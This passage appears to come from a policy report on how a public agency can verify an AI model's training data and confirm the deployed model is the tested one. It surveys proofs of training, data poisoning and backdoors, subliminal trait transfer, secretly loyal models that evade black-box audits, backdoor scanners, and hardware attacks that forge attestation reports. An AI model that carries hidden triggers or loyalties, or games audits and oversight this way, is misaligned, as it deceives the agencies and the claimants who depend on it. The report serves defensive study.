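Suppose the supplier says it trained the model on a certain article between checkpoints 7 and 8. At checkpoint 7, the model's error on the article is 3.2, the same as its average error on the held-out examples, so memorisation is zero. At checkpoint 8, the average is still 3.2 but the error on the article is 3.0, so memorisation has jumped to 0.2, which fits the supplier's claim. If many articles from that stretch of data show no such jump, the supplier probably skipped them or made up the checkpoint.

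The auditor can also put an upper limit on how much of the data the supplier skipped. The auditor ranks the held-out examples by the size of their jumps and finds the level below which the lowest 10% fall. Examples the model trained on should seldom fall below that level, while skipped examples should behave like held-out ones and fall below it about 10% of the time. If 5% of the supposed training examples fall below the level, the supplier can have skipped at most half of the supposed training examples, because skipping more would push that figure above 5%.

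#### What the method catches

Choi and colleagues tested this on a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early language model, which they trained on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They also examined public checkpoints of other models with up to a billion weights. Checking 1% of the examples took 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting any parts of the training that the auditor had to repeat.

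The researchers then tested ways a dishonest supplier might cheat. In one attack, they joined the start of one training run to the end of another, to hide the data that the second run had used early on. The weights jumped abruptly at the join, and after it the model showed no memory of the first run's data. They tried to smooth over such a jump with invented checkpoints, each a blend of the two real ones, but these failed the memorisation test. The test also detected when a supplier had secretly skipped even a small share of the data.

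Secret additions were harder to detect, and they should worry the agency most. The memorisation test can't find the contractor's credit records because the auditor doesn't know to test for them. Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to a single stretch of the training run, equal to 5% of that stretch when the data was program code and 50% when it was more of the same web text. The weights changed by a suspicious amount, and retraining the stretch gave a different result from the one reported. A modest addition in a few places would escape detection. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors, which can involve very little data.

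The method also has practical drawbacks. The supplier must trust the auditor with its most valuable secrets, which are the data, the code and the weights, and the agency must trust the auditor's report. The auditor needs hardware that can repeat parts of the training run. The method does not work for reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because that data does not exist before training starts. Developers now use reinforcement learning for a large part of the work on language models like the drafting model. The 2023 method is therefore best seen as the start of a line of research, not as a service that an agency could buy.

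### Recording the run as it happens

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes how to do the checking during the training run. Its main aim is to stop researchers from misreporting their experiments, but a public body could use the same evidence.

In Liu and Sharma's system, a second program runs beside the training software and records every update to the weights. Each record contains fingerprints of the weights before and after the update, the training software's internal state, and the batch of data. The program waits until the trainer has committed to these fingerprints, then decides at random whether to repeat the update and compare the results, so the trainer can't behave honestly only on the updates that will be checked. Each record also includes a hash of the previous one and a signature from a key that the program uses once and then discards, so nobody can rewrite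 an earlier record.

Any number of outside checkers can read the finished record, called a witness, on a single processor core without seeing the training data. The trainer bears most of the overhead. On a model with 2 billion weights, the largest tested, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory when the program repeated 1% of the updates.

#### Can a supplier prove that it did not use something?

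Liu and Sharma say their method can show that a model did not use a given piece of data, as well as that it did, which most earlier methods could not do. Their program slides a window of fixed length, for instance 32 tokens, along the training text and records a fingerprint of the text in the window at every position. To find out whether the run used a certain document, a checker computes the document's fingerprints in the same way and searches the record for them. If they are missing, the document was not in the declared data. The random repeats are meant to make it risky to use undeclared data.

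This would be valuable to an agency that is buying the drafting model. It could write 200 test letters and ask whether any had been in the training data. The US memorandum M-25-21 encourages agencies to make this check but provides no technical means to do it.

The search finds only exact matches. It would miss a translated or reworded test letter, even though training on that letter would still give the model an unfair advantage. The checker also has to know what to look for, so the agency would find the credit records only if it already suspected they had been used and had a copy. The record starts when the training run starts, so if the supplier further trained an existing model, the record does not cover the data behind the original.

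#### How a supplier could still cheat

A secret addition is more likely to be caught if the supplier spreads it over more updates. If each update has a 1% chance of being repeated, a supplier that cheats in 300 updates has about a 5% chance of escaping detection. In Liu and Sharma's experiments, which spread the attacks evenly over the run, the system caught nearly every attack large enough to poison a model. It was clearly better at catching secret additions than Choi and colleagues' method.

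A supplier could instead put all of its undeclared data into one update, and would then escape detection 99 times in 100. One update can hold a lot of text, nearly half a million tokens in the GPT-2 experiments. Later training might erase most of what the model learned from that update, but the published tests do not show how much would remain. The supplier and the agency could agree on a higher rate of repeats, which would slow training.

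A more serious weakness is that the recording program runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer controls the training software, the data and the storage. They scramble the recorder's code so that the trainer should be unable to extract its keys or imitate its behaviour, but they acknowledge that this is an engineering assumption. A supplier that unscrambled the code could produce a flawless record of a training run that never took place. Liu and Sharma's security proofs are for a version that backs up the recorder with cryptography. In practice they used scrambled code because it is faster, so the low overheads apply to the version with the weaker guarantee.

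### Training inside trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment protects the recorder better than scrambled code does. In *Laminator*, Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024) run the whole training job inside one, using SGX, a feature of Intel server processors. When training ends, the hardware signs a statement that ties together the hashes of the training data and the finished model, the model's design and the training settings. Anyone who trusts Intel's keys can verify the statement any number of times without seeing the data or the model.

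The statement also identifies the program that did the training. A checker can read that program to see whether it opens any files besides the ones in the statement. This gives the agency good evidence for the second half of the data claim. If the program reads only the agency's old claims, the contractor cannot add the credit records during that run.

One of the test models is similar in type to the fraud classifier. It uses US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The smaller version had 12,290 weights and was trained on about 24,000 records. Training took 11 seconds, and hashing and signing added 0.035 seconds, or 0.32%. That was the highest overhead of any training run in the study, and the overhead for models trained on larger sets of images and text was 0.01% or less.

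These percentages exclude the time added by the protected environment itself, because Duddu and colleagues compared each run with the same run in the same environment without attestation. Training took a long time, almost 11 hours for an image classifier with 14.7 million weights and 59 hours for a text classifier with 2 million. The tests used an ordinary processor, whereas developers train large models on graphics chips. Newer Nvidia chips have protected modes, which Duddu and colleagues planned to support. A benefits agency could reasonably ask for attested training of the fraud classifier today, but Laminator provides no evidence that a developer could do the same for a large language model.

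A supplier that extracted the hardware's signing key could forge the statement. Whether that is realistic depends on how trusted hardware works and fails. It would be easier for the contractor to train a model inside the protected environment, train it further outside on the credit records, and deliver the second version. The agency would catch this only if it compared the hash of the delivered file with the hash in the statement.

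### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

With a zero-knowledge proof, the agency does not have to trust a chip maker. The supplier commits to the data and the weights. It then translates each training update into a large set of equations that the hidden numbers can satisfy only if the supplier performed the update correctly, and produces a proof that they do. It can combine the proofs for thousands of updates into one. The agency checks this final proof in a fraction of a second, and all it learns about the data is that running the declared procedure on the committed files produced the committed weights.

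The difficulty is how much computation the proof takes. Duddu and colleagues cite a 2023 system that proves the training of a logistic regression, a simple formula that multiplies each fact about a case by a weight and adds up the results. For 262,144 records with 1,024 facts each, training and proving took 72 seconds per pass over the data. They call this expensive, and it does take many times longer than ordinary training. But some fraud classifiers are no more complicated than a logistic regression, and several hundred thousand old claims is about the same amount of data. A hundred passes would take two hours, which is a short time for a model that will score claimants for years.

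Neural networks, which have many layers of such formulas, are more demanding. Liu and Sharma report that a 2025 system called zkDL takes just under a second to prove each update to a model with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving a run of 18,000 updates, as many as in the GPT-2 experiment, would take about five hours. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, the same number of updates to a model with 2 billion weights would take more than a month, and leading language models are much larger. Liu and Sharma conclude that such methods are usually too slow to be practical. They describe a 2026 proposal for proving the training of the most advanced models as a formal sketch that relies on dedicated hardware.

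A supplier can reduce the work by proving only the last stage, fine-tuning, which trains an existing model a little further, for example on an agency's past letters. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) use a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. They report 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step, so 1,000 steps would take about five to nine hours. The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes and takes less than a fifth of a second to check. To make the proof feasible, they replaced some of the model's arithmetic with approximations, which made it 2–3% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text.

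Another group needs to confirm these figures. The paper's introduction and survey of earlier work include irrelevant passages on Wi-Fi gesture recognition and contactless lung tests, which reduces confidence in the rest. Even if the figures are right, the proof covers only the training done after starting from a public model. It could show that the drafting model was fine-tuned on the agency's letters, but not what was in the enormous quantity of text used to train the public model.

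| Method | Size of models | Cost of the evidence | Whom or what the agency must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of training data (Choi and colleagues) | 70 million to 1 billion weights | 1.3% of training, plus any retraining | An auditor who sees everything |
| Training Witnesses (Liu and Sharma) | 100 million to 2 billion weights | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Scrambled code on the supplier's machine |
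| Laminator (Duddu and colleagues) | 12,290 to 14.7 million weights | Up to 0.32%, excluding the cost of the protected environment | The chip maker and its keys |
| Zero-knowledge, logistic regression | About 1,000 weights | 72 seconds per pass, including training | The cryptography |
| Zero-knowledge, neural network (zkDL) | 10 million weights | Just under a second per update | The cryptography |
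| Zero-knowledge, fine-tuning (Akgül and colleagues) | Small additions to an existing language model | 17 to 31 seconds per step | The cryptography, and whoever trained the original model |

The strongest evidence is available for the simplest models, such as the fraud classifier, which is small and has a known dataset. Such evidence is also important there because the classifier directly affects people's income. An agency buying one could require attested or proven training in the contract. It can't currently do this for the drafting model, where a signed list and a published summary are about the most it can expect.

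### Good proofs of bad data

All of these proofs establish facts about files, not whether the files' contents are true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how cryptographic tools can secure AI, gives the example of a report that it is raining in New York. A trusted computer can show that a program fetched the report from a particular website, but not that the report is accurate.

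Proof of which data a model was trained on also does not show that the data is accurate. A contractor could have made a cryptographic commitment to HMRC's false emigration records, trained a classifier on them inside trusted hardware and supplied a valid proof of every step, and the classifier would still have been wrong.

A hash also cannot show whether the supplier used a text lawfully, because it is the same whether the text was licensed or stolen. The G7 list has a field for the licence, and Akgül and colleagues include licences in the data to which the supplier commits. Both prevent the supplier from changing its account later, but somebody still has to check that the licence is genuine and covers model training. For benefit records, lawfulness also depends on why the agency collected them and what the law allows it to do with them, which no calculation on the files can determine.

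Computers can help somewhat more with checking whether the data is representative. Laminator can sign a statistic about the training data, such as the proportion of women among all cases or among those marked as fraud, without revealing any individual record. In tests, this added at most about 2% to the time. The agency could compare the signed figures with figures for its own claimants. But the comparison covers only characteristics that somebody recorded, and the proportions can be correct even when the selection was skewed. For example, the data may contain the right share of women even though investigators checked single mothers far more often than anyone else.

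Duddu and colleagues therefore combine their hardware statements with external certificates. A body that knows the data examines it and signs its hash, and the hardware then shows that the model was trained on this dataset and no other. For the fraud classifier, the agency is the obvious certifier, because it can find out how its investigators chose their cases and how often appeals overturned their findings. Nobody knows the drafting model's data that well, because it includes more text than any institution could read. A certifier could vouch for the sources and a sample of the text, but would have to accept the rest without checking it.

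## Can a model be compromised although its data looks clean?

Researchers have used two methods to compromise models through data that looks clean. Some hid a few harmful documents in a dataset so large that an inspector would probably never find one. Others trained models on data that looks harmless even to a reader who knows what to look for. Both methods are forms of data poisoning, which means planting examples in training data to change the model's behavior.

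### How few documents does it take?

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data. Even 0.1% of a large dataset is a lot of text, so larger models seemed harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The team added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each dataset to make the model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase.

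The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In the largest dataset, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the text. Success depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. The team saw the same pattern when it fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger.

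Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that produces gibberish, a modest goal for an attacker, because they could measure the effect straight after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The team did not test whether a backdoor would survive realistic training of that kind. In a smaller experiment, with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

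A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous backdoor through the whole training process. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion weights on poisoned text, then used clean data to train them as agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The trigger was an ordinary file path containing a company's name, meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. The backdoor survived the clean training when 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned. The largest model issued the command in 51% of single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts for 93% of the prompts. For the smallest model, the 32-attempt figure was only 13%. Without the trigger, the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests and almost never issued the command, so they would probably have passed an agency's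 acceptance tests.

But 0.1% of that dataset was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts, and with 250 it failed on every prompt in all five runs. Hu and colleagues ran each of these smaller tests only once, on fairly small models. Even so, 250 documents seem to be enough for a simple behaviour measured before the later training, while a harmful action that has to survive that training seems to need many more.

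An attacker also has to get the documents into the dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that attackers can do this through public comment areas, where they can add text to websites they do not own. Some of that text is lost when developers collect and filter web pages, so a model may learn from far fewer documents than the attacker posts.

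### What can a sample certify?

Suppose the drafting model's training set has 100 million documents, of which 250 are planted. An inspector reads 4,000 at random, the number that China's standard requires. Each document has a 250 in 100 million chance of being planted, so the chance that the sample contains none is:

(1 − 0.0000025)^4,000 ≈ 0.99

The sample therefore has about a 1% chance of containing at least one planted document. To raise that chance to 95%, the inspector would have to read about 1.2 million documents, which would take about twelve years of full-time work at one minute per document.

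A clean sample can show that a recognisable kind of bad material is rare, but not that it is absent. If none of the 4,000 documents is bad, the inspector can be 95% confident that bad documents make up less than about 0.075% of the dataset. A dataset of 100 million documents could still contain about 75,000 bad ones, 300 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to compromise a model.

Software can scan every document instead of a sample, but it still has to recognize the poisoned ones. A filter could probably catch pages of gibberish. The more effective of the poisoned documents that Hu and colleagues tried read like ordinary technical prose, so a filter would have little to distinguish them by.

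Sampling works much better for the fraud classifier. If 250 of 300,000 old claims are false, a sample of 4,000 has about a 96% chance of including at least one, which the inspector can check against the original case file. The figure of 250 may not apply to such a model, though, because these experiments all used language models.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up traits from another model's output even when that output never mentions them, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. Researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with, for example, cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a student model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says the cat. This matters for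 provenance because developers often train models on text that other models wrote.

In these experiments, the preference transferred only when the teacher and student shared a starting point, in practice the same base model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 did not pass it on to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that a preference for cats slightly shifts which numbers the teacher picks, and that training on those numbers gives the student the same preference only if its internal structure is nearly the same as the teacher's. Shuffling the numbers destroys the signal.

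Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a teacher model's output reflects the weight change that gave it its trait, the student's first training step moves the student's weights partly in the same direction. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that this guarantee covers the first step when both models have the same starting weights, not a whole training run.

A teacher model can pass on more than a preference for animals this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on the teacher's number sequences replied in French to 23.5% of such prompts and to none of the others. In another test, the teacher cheated at computer chess, and its students tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. Dubiński and colleagues call their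 results an existence proof. Most of their students were trained on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which contain far more information than finished text. A student trained only on the text needed 50 times as much data and reached 17% at best.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the effect did not appear in three open models when all of their weights were trained. It did appear under LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. An agency could still be affected, because it might well choose LoRA to adapt a language model to its own letters.

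The attack in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) doesn't need a shared starting point. The researchers instructed a teacher model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, while writing short answers to everyday requests. They then deleted every answer in which they could detect a reference to the target. Models from other families trained on the remaining answers still came to favour it. Filters that searched for suspicious words or meanings removed at most 6% of the poisoned answers, even when given a full description of the attack. Rewriting every answer with another model weakened the effect but usually didn't remove it. GPT-4.1 named Reagan as a favourite 60% of the time after rewriting, compared with 80% when the researchers instead removed a tenth of the answers at random.

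Unlike in the gibberish experiments, the success of this attack depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, which was 100% in the main tests. A company that sells an agency a ready-made set of example letters could carry out this attack, but someone who plants a few web pages could not.

### Hidden loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a small group could use AI to seize power, and that models secretly loyal to the head of an institution would make this easier. A secretly loyal model that drafts letters could describe a disputed policy slightly more favorably in every letter without any single letter looking wrong.

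There is little evidence of secret loyalties in deployed systems. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* reports that Grok 4, a deployed model, consulted Elon Musk's views on political questions. Its developer, xAI, said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) reports that some AI systems play down their own creators' controversies more than other companies'. Neither case shows that anyone built in a loyalty on purpose.

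In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) deliberately compromised three sizes of an open model. They fine-tuned the models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already leaned that way. The models did so in about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger this behavior, and in at most 1 in 40 similar conversations where they were supposed to refuse.

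Auditors who could only talk to the models tried five techniques, including asking the model outright. None found anything unless the auditor knew which politician to ask about, and even then none succeeded more than 17% of the time. An agency could list likely beneficiaries, such as the supplier's owners or a foreign government, and test each one. Lamerton and Roger think this could work, but say that testing a broad list would take too many resources.

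Inspecting the training data worked better. Another AI model rated how concerning 100 random conversations were. When an eighth of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations it rated most concerning were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the top three was. These samples are tiny, and conversations that encourage political violence are much easier to spot than a slight bias in official letters.

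The loyalty was also hard to install, taking about 60,000 training conversations, compared with fewer than 1,000 for a backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase. That makes an insider a more likely source than a stranger posting on the web. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* forecasts that several states will have covert insiders at the leading AI companies by the time AI research is automated, but it does not count known cases.

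### Can inspectors find a backdoor in the finished model?

The US intelligence programme that Reese and colleagues describe found backdoors most easily in small models. Several papers report high success rates for their detectors. *EntropyScan* (2026) covers models that handle both images and text, *TokenScanner* (2026) covers small add-ons for image generators, and *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) and *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cover language models. *LoRAScan* (2026) presents a method for rejecting suspicious prompts while a language model is in use.

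| Detector | What it examined | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| *EntropyScan* | 192 models, half of them clean | 97.3% | None |
| *TokenScanner* | Add-ons for image generators | 96.55% | 10.95% of clean add-ons |
| *LoRAScan* | 24,950 prompts, half of them clean | 98.49% of triggered prompts | 3.41% of clean prompts |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Small fine-tuned language models | All | 2 of 6 clean models in one test, none after a correction |
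| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | 22 model files | 4 of 5 | All 17 clean files marked suspicious |

These rates come from attacks that the researchers chose, and they may not hold elsewhere. The two false alarms in the fourth row came from clean models that had learned at a quarter of the usual speed. An agency's supplier will have its own training settings, which the detector's designers never saw. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested four existing scanners on prompts for models that produce both text and images, and detection was close to zero for most triggers. The one exception was a gibberish detector, which flagged 70% of prompts containing lookalike letters.

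False alarms are a practical problem because backdoored models are presumably rare. Suppose an agency uses a detector as good as TokenScanner to screen 1,000 add-ons, 10 of which have a backdoor. It would find nearly all 10 but would also flag about 108 clean ones, and someone would have to examine every flagged add-on. The scanner in the last row cleared none of the clean files, so it would give an agency no grounds for accepting a model.

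Inspecting weights also requires access to them, and an agency that rents the drafting model can only ask it questions. When Draganov and colleagues questioned models with a simple planted preference, their audit flagged something odd every time, but it also flagged clean models in 30% of cases. It did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

Scanners and monitors are often AI models too, so an attacker can poison them. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a 2026 finding that 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter. It advises governments not to get their evaluation tools from the supplier of the system being tested, and to buy AI from several companies.

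### What a record of the data still offers

A record of where data came from won't reveal a poisoned document that looks clean, but it narrows down who could have planted the document and helps investigators trace the damage afterwards. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with audits of the dataset as a whole and of the finished model. Hu and colleagues want developers to treat the origin of pretraining text as part of an agent's security, but they consider it more practical to check the agent's commands before they run.

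Only people who could edit the agency's case system, prepare the export or handle it at the contractor could have planted false claims in the fraud classifier's training data. If an inspector later finds any, the access logs may show who entered them, and the signed export shows whether they were there before the contractor received the data. The agency could then use a bill of materials to identify which models to retrain.

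Recording which model wrote the text in a purchased dataset is also useful. If somebody later found a hidden preference in that teacher model, the agency would know which datasets to distrust, even though nothing in them looks wrong.

Web text is harder to trace. If the drafting model's developer recorded the address and collection date of every page, it could find other documents from a poisoned site and tell customers which versions of the model were trained on them. But anyone able to post a comment on that site could have planted the poisoned text.

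## How can an agency know that the tested model is the one running?

Once the benefits agency has tested and accepted the fraud classifier, it holds a file with a known hash. The simplest way to check that this file is still the one scoring claims is to hash it again each time the server starts. This catches accidents, such as an unannounced update by a contractor, but not a dishonest administrator, who can make the server hash the approved file and then load a different one.

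If the classifier moves to a rented cloud, the agency must also worry about the cloud provider's staff. Cloud customers share computers, and each gets a virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer. A program called the hypervisor manages the virtual machines and can normally read or change anything inside them. In *AMD SEV-SNP*, a guide to the chip maker AMD's trusted execution environment, Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) point out that cloud providers restrain their staff with background checks and audits, which do not remove this access.

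A trusted execution environment removes much of the hypervisor's power over a virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has, and it detects the hypervisor's attempts to alter that memory. It also signs the reports used in remote attestation. An agency can use attestation wherever it controls the virtual machine or the server. It has less evidence when it reaches a model only through the supplier's service, as with the drafting model.

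### Remote attestation, step by step

AMD's version, which has the same basic plan as Intel's, starts with a secret built into each chip at the factory. A small, separate processor inside the chip protects the secret and derives a signing key from it, where the hypervisor can't access them.

The key also depends on the version of the chip's firmware, its built-in security software, so a machine with outdated firmware can't pass for an updated one. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that the chip hashes the secret repeatedly, and more times for older versions. In simplified form, version 20 receives a secret hashed 235 times, and version 21 receives one hashed 234 times. Version 21 can hash its secret once more to get version 20's, but version 20 can't get version 21's because nobody can run a hash backwards.

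When the virtual machine starts, the chip measures the software, which means that it hashes the software before running it. Each new hash includes the previous one, with H again as the hash function:

M1 = H( start-up software )

M2 = H( M1, operating system )

M3 = H( M2, scoring program )

The final value, M3, changes if anyone alters any of the three. The weights may be too large to load at this stage, so the agency writes their approved hash into the scoring program. The program later hashes the weights file and stops if the result doesn't match the approved hash. Anyone who changes the approved hash also changes the program, and therefore M3.

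The agency runs a checking server elsewhere, which sends the virtual machine a random number. The chip returns a signed report containing M3, the firmware version and the random number, which prevents anyone from presenting an old report as a new one. The checking server verifies the signature against AMD's certificates, then compares M3 with a list of approved values that the agency computed from the software it tested.

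The weights stay encrypted on the cloud provider's disks until every check succeeds. The checking server then sends the decryption key directly into the protected memory, and the classifier can start running.

A contractor's employee might try to install a version that never flags claims from certain addresses. If the employee replaces only the weights file, the scoring program detects the wrong hash and stops. If the employee also removes that check from the program, M3 changes, and the checking server does not release the key. Moving everything to an unprotected machine also fails, because that machine can't sign a valid report. But last year's version of the classifier would pass if its M3 were still on the approved list, so the agency has to remove each version's M3 from the list when it retires that version.

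Someone who substitutes a different model doesn't need the key to the approved weights, so the same checks must also control where claims are sent. The virtual machine creates a key for its network connection and includes a hash of that key in the signed report. The agency's case system then sends claims only over a connection that uses this key. The virtual machine could also sign every score it produces, so that the agency could tell which version had scored a claim if the claimant appealed two years later. A department following Canada's rule on keeping old versions would then know which one to retrieve.

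The attestation report describes the software as it was at startup. If the scoring program can download new weights while it runs, the report will not show the change. The agency should therefore approve only programs that can't do this, and require a new report after every restart.

### Language models and graphics processors

The fraud classifier can run on an ordinary processor, but a large language model usually needs graphics processors, whose memory is outside the main processor's protection. Nvidia introduced a protected mode with its H100 chip and began shipping chips with that mode in 2023. The graphics chip has its own built-in key and signs a report on its firmware and settings. A program in the protected virtual machine checks that report before sending the chip any data, and encrypts the weights and prompts it sends.

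The graphics chip's report does not identify the model, so the measured program on the main processor still has to check the weights. An agency running a language model therefore needs reports from both the graphics chip and the main processor, and evidence that the two reports came from the same computer.

The protection slows language models only slightly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) found that models on the H100 produced 4–8% less text per second in protected mode, and that the loss shrank with longer inputs and larger batches of requests. At that rate, an agency with 100 graphics chips would need four to nine more to do the same work. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) measured a slowdown below 7% for most typical requests and close to zero for the largest models. Moving encrypted data between the processors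 caused most of the delay, while the calculations ran at almost full speed.

Chrapek and colleagues also ran language models on Intel processors without graphics chips. Protection reduced throughput by less than 10% and increased latency by less than 20%. Performance is therefore a weak reason for an agency to refuse attestation, although agencies need skilled staff to set it up and maintain the list of approved software.

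### Letting outsiders check

Publishing the approved list in a log lets people outside the agency compare the report with it too. Apple announced an early example, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024. It runs AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes the measurement of every version of its server software in a log that it can add to but can't edit without being detected. A user's phone sends a request only to a server whose attested measurement appears in the log. Apple also releases the software so that researchers can look for flaws in it.

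The log prevents Apple from secretly running a special version for one customer, since phones would refuse to use a version that is missing from the log, but it does not prevent Apple from approving bad software. The main weakness is that Apple makes the server chips, the server software and the phones that do the checking, so users still depend heavily on one company.

A benefits agency could publish a log of the hash of each version of its fraud classifier and the dates when that version was in use. The hashes reveal nothing about how the classifier scores a claim, so they would not help fraudsters. A welfare adviser could see, for example, that the agency replaced the classifier in March and again in June, and ask for the error rate of each version. An auditor or another public body could keep the log, so that the agency would not be vouching for itself.

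### Accredited clouds and isolated networks

Accreditation is the more familiar form of assurance. In the United States, the FedRAMP programme authorises cloud services for government use after an assessment of their security controls. These controls cover, for example, who can log in, how the provider handles flaws and whether it keeps records of access.

Under US Department of Defense guidance (DoD, 2025), the computers and software that host a model need a security authorisation. A FedRAMP authorisation is enough for public information at the department's Impact Level 2, while non-public information requires extra controls at Level 4. These levels are based on how sensitive the data held in the cloud may be, so two agencies could run completely different models on the same authorised cloud.

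The model goes through a separate assessment, which should include integrity checks and a code review. The team adds the results to the authorisation file for the hosting system. An agency can use that file to identify the model that the assessors examined, but not to confirm that the same model is running a year later. DoD notes that AI systems may change continually during operation. Its guide lets each organisation decide which of the recommended measures are appropriate and feasible.

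An isolated, or air-gapped, network has no outside connection, so the supplier can't silently update a model there and an attacker on the internet can't reach it directly. Staff have to bring in each new version and can check its hash and signature when they do. Ireland's cybersecurity agency, NCSC-IE, recommends similar checks for ordinary networks. Its voluntary guidance, *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, advises public bodies to keep a version history for their models, check incoming files against their provenance records, and import outside models only from an approved list.

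An administrator inside the isolated network can still replace a file once it is there. Isolation also delays security updates, since staff have to carry each one in. An agency can combine isolation with attestation by putting the checking server inside the network and bringing in copies of the chip maker's certificates.

| Safeguard | What it shows about the model | Who could still swap the model unnoticed |
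|---|---|---|
| Hash check at start-up | The file on the disk is the tested one | An administrator of the server |
| Accredited cloud | At most, which model the assessors examined | An administrator at the agency or the cloud provider |
| Isolated network | Which models entered, if staff check them on arrival | An administrator inside the network |
| Remote attestation | Which software and weights the machine loaded | Anyone who can forge the hardware's reports or edit the approved list |

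### How attackers have defeated trusted hardware

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, demonstrates an attack that spies on a server's memory for less than $1,000. The paper reports that earlier research put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. The attack was one of three that researchers disclosed in autumn 2025. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory.

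The attacks exploit a design trade-off in server chips. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that these chips encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time, so an observer can recognise repeated data. Intel's earlier chips for personal computers avoided this problem but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel wanted to protect up to a terabyte on servers. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the encryption on current processors with an update.

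The WireTap attack, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes the encrypted memory. Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, also interferes with that memory and can read protected data. KU Leuven warns that data centre maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could carry out Battering RAM without leaving a trace.

TEE.fail poses the greatest threat to the claim that the tested model is the one running. Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel server with up-to-date security software. With that key, they could sign a report stating that any machine was running any software. They also ran a language model application with no protection and passed Nvidia's check by presenting a report from a different computer. An agency relying on those reports would have accepted any model the attacker chose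 to run.

In May 2026, Shen and Qin published an attack on Milan, the first generation of AMD server chips with this form of protection. The attack needs no physical access. An attacker with full control of the server's software can extract the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys, and can then forge reports for any firmware version. The repeated hashing no longer helps, because the attacker has the secret at the start of the chain. Cloud operators normally have this level of control, and attestation is supposed to protect customers from them.

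| Attack | What it defeated | Access needed | Cost of equipment | Maker's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, including its attestation keys | Physical | Up to $1,000 | Intel: outside the scope of the protection |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Brief physical access | Under €50 | Intel: out of scope, but a feature of newer chips helps |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and Nvidia's attestation | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD: out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
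| Shen and Qin's attack (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP on Milan chips | Full control of the server's software | No special hardware | AMD acknowledged the first of two flaws and issued a security brief |

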